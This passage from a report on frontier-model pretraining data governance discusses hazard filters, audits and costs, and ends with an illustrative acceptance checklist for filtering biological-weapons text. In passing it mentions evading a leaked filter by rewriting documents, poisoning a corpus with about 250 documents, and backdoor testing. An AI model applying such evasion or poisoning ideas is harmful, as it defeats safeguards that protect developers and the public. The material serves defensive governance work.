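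In *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, Thakur and Hausenloy argue that synthetic data could weaken both kinds of control. They warn that it could help malicious actors and cause biases or a gradual drift in a model's values. They also propose using it to reinforce desired values, and experiments by Tice's and Minder's teams give that idea some support.

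**Secrecy.** Developers may regard the composition of their corpus as a trade secret, and safety is another reason not to publish everything. *Deep Ignorance* withheld its filtered pretraining data as a precaution. An attacker with a copy of a filter could rewrite documents until they passed. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that developers report safety information confidentially to governments and independent experts. These reports could include filter error rates and samples of the removed text, but the public would have to trust the recipients.

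Running a classifier takes fairly little compute. Minder and colleagues scored a pool of about 1.15 trillion tokens in 579 GPU-hours. Testing whether the filter changes the model takes far more, because very small models learn too little dangerous science for a filter to make a visible difference. One pretraining run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 H100 hours, so training a filtered model and an unfiltered one for comparison would take about 31,000.

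Filtering mistakes can cost even more. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again. Developers could spread the cost by sharing filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes shared filters for weapons-related text and child sexual abuse material among its priorities.

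Publishing the whole corpus would let anyone inspect it, but developers may have no right to redistribute the copyrighted work and personal data it contains. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) describes this limit and some partial alternatives, such as tools that let people check whether a dataset contains their data. These tools don't measure how much hazardous text remains. An auditor could estimate that by inspecting a random sample on the developer's premises, without publishing it.

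### An illustrative acceptance file

The illustrative file below does not describe any developer's practice. It covers an imaginary training run for a text model, using 10 billion documents, or about 10 trillion tokens, with biological weapons as the named hazard. None of the numerical limits comes from an experiment at frontier scale.

| Item | Threshold, or reason for having none | Evidence behind it |
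|---|---|---|
| Scope | None, because choosing which hazards to cover is a policy decision | A signed statement of the hazard, model size and planned later training |
| Manifest | Every training file matches its recorded hash and has a source, date and licence | Training logs, with random steps replayed |
| Known illegal material | No matches | Lists from child-protection organisations |
| Filter misses | At most 2% of expert-labelled hazardous documents, tested separately by language and type of text | A filter with about this miss rate worked for the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* |
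| Hazardous text left after filtering | None in 300,000 random documents | 95% confidence in a rate below one in 100,000, if the readers miss nothing; up to 100,000 documents could remain |
| False alarms | No limit on the share removed, because the lost ability matters more; average test scores may fall by at most 3 points | Three small proxy runs on each version of the corpus; the variation seen in DataDecide could explain smaller drops |
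| Hazard knowledge in a filtered proxy | Within 3 points of guessing on about 1,000 questions, with each answer scored separately | A matching unfiltered proxy must score well above guessing, or the test shows nothing |
| Text about AI | None, because no study has established a safe amount | The measured share, and tests of behaviour after later training, as Tice and colleagues did |
| Synthetic text | No limit on the share, because the effect depends on which model wrote it | The name of each generating model and its results on tests for unwanted traits |
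| Deliberate poisoning | None for sampling, which would almost certainly miss 250 documents | Access records for the corpus and backdoor tests of the model |
| Changes during training | No new source or filter version without repeating the affected checks | The updated manifest and tests of saved versions of the model |
| Finished model | Hazard score still within 3 points of guessing after every later stage, and below a limit set in advance after fine-tuning on 300 million relevant tokens | The fine-tuning test in *Deep Ignorance*; the limit has to come from a risk assessment |
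| Hazardous text supplied in a prompt | None for the corpus, because filtering does not prevent this misuse | Separate tests of the safeguards on the deployed system |

The developer can complete most of these checks before the expensive run begins, but the last three rows keep acceptance provisional until the model is finished. A team other than the one that built the corpus should select the samples and keep the results of every attempt.

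If the finished model fails the hazard test, the developer can restrict who uses it or pretrain again, using the manifest to decide which sources and filter versions to examine first.
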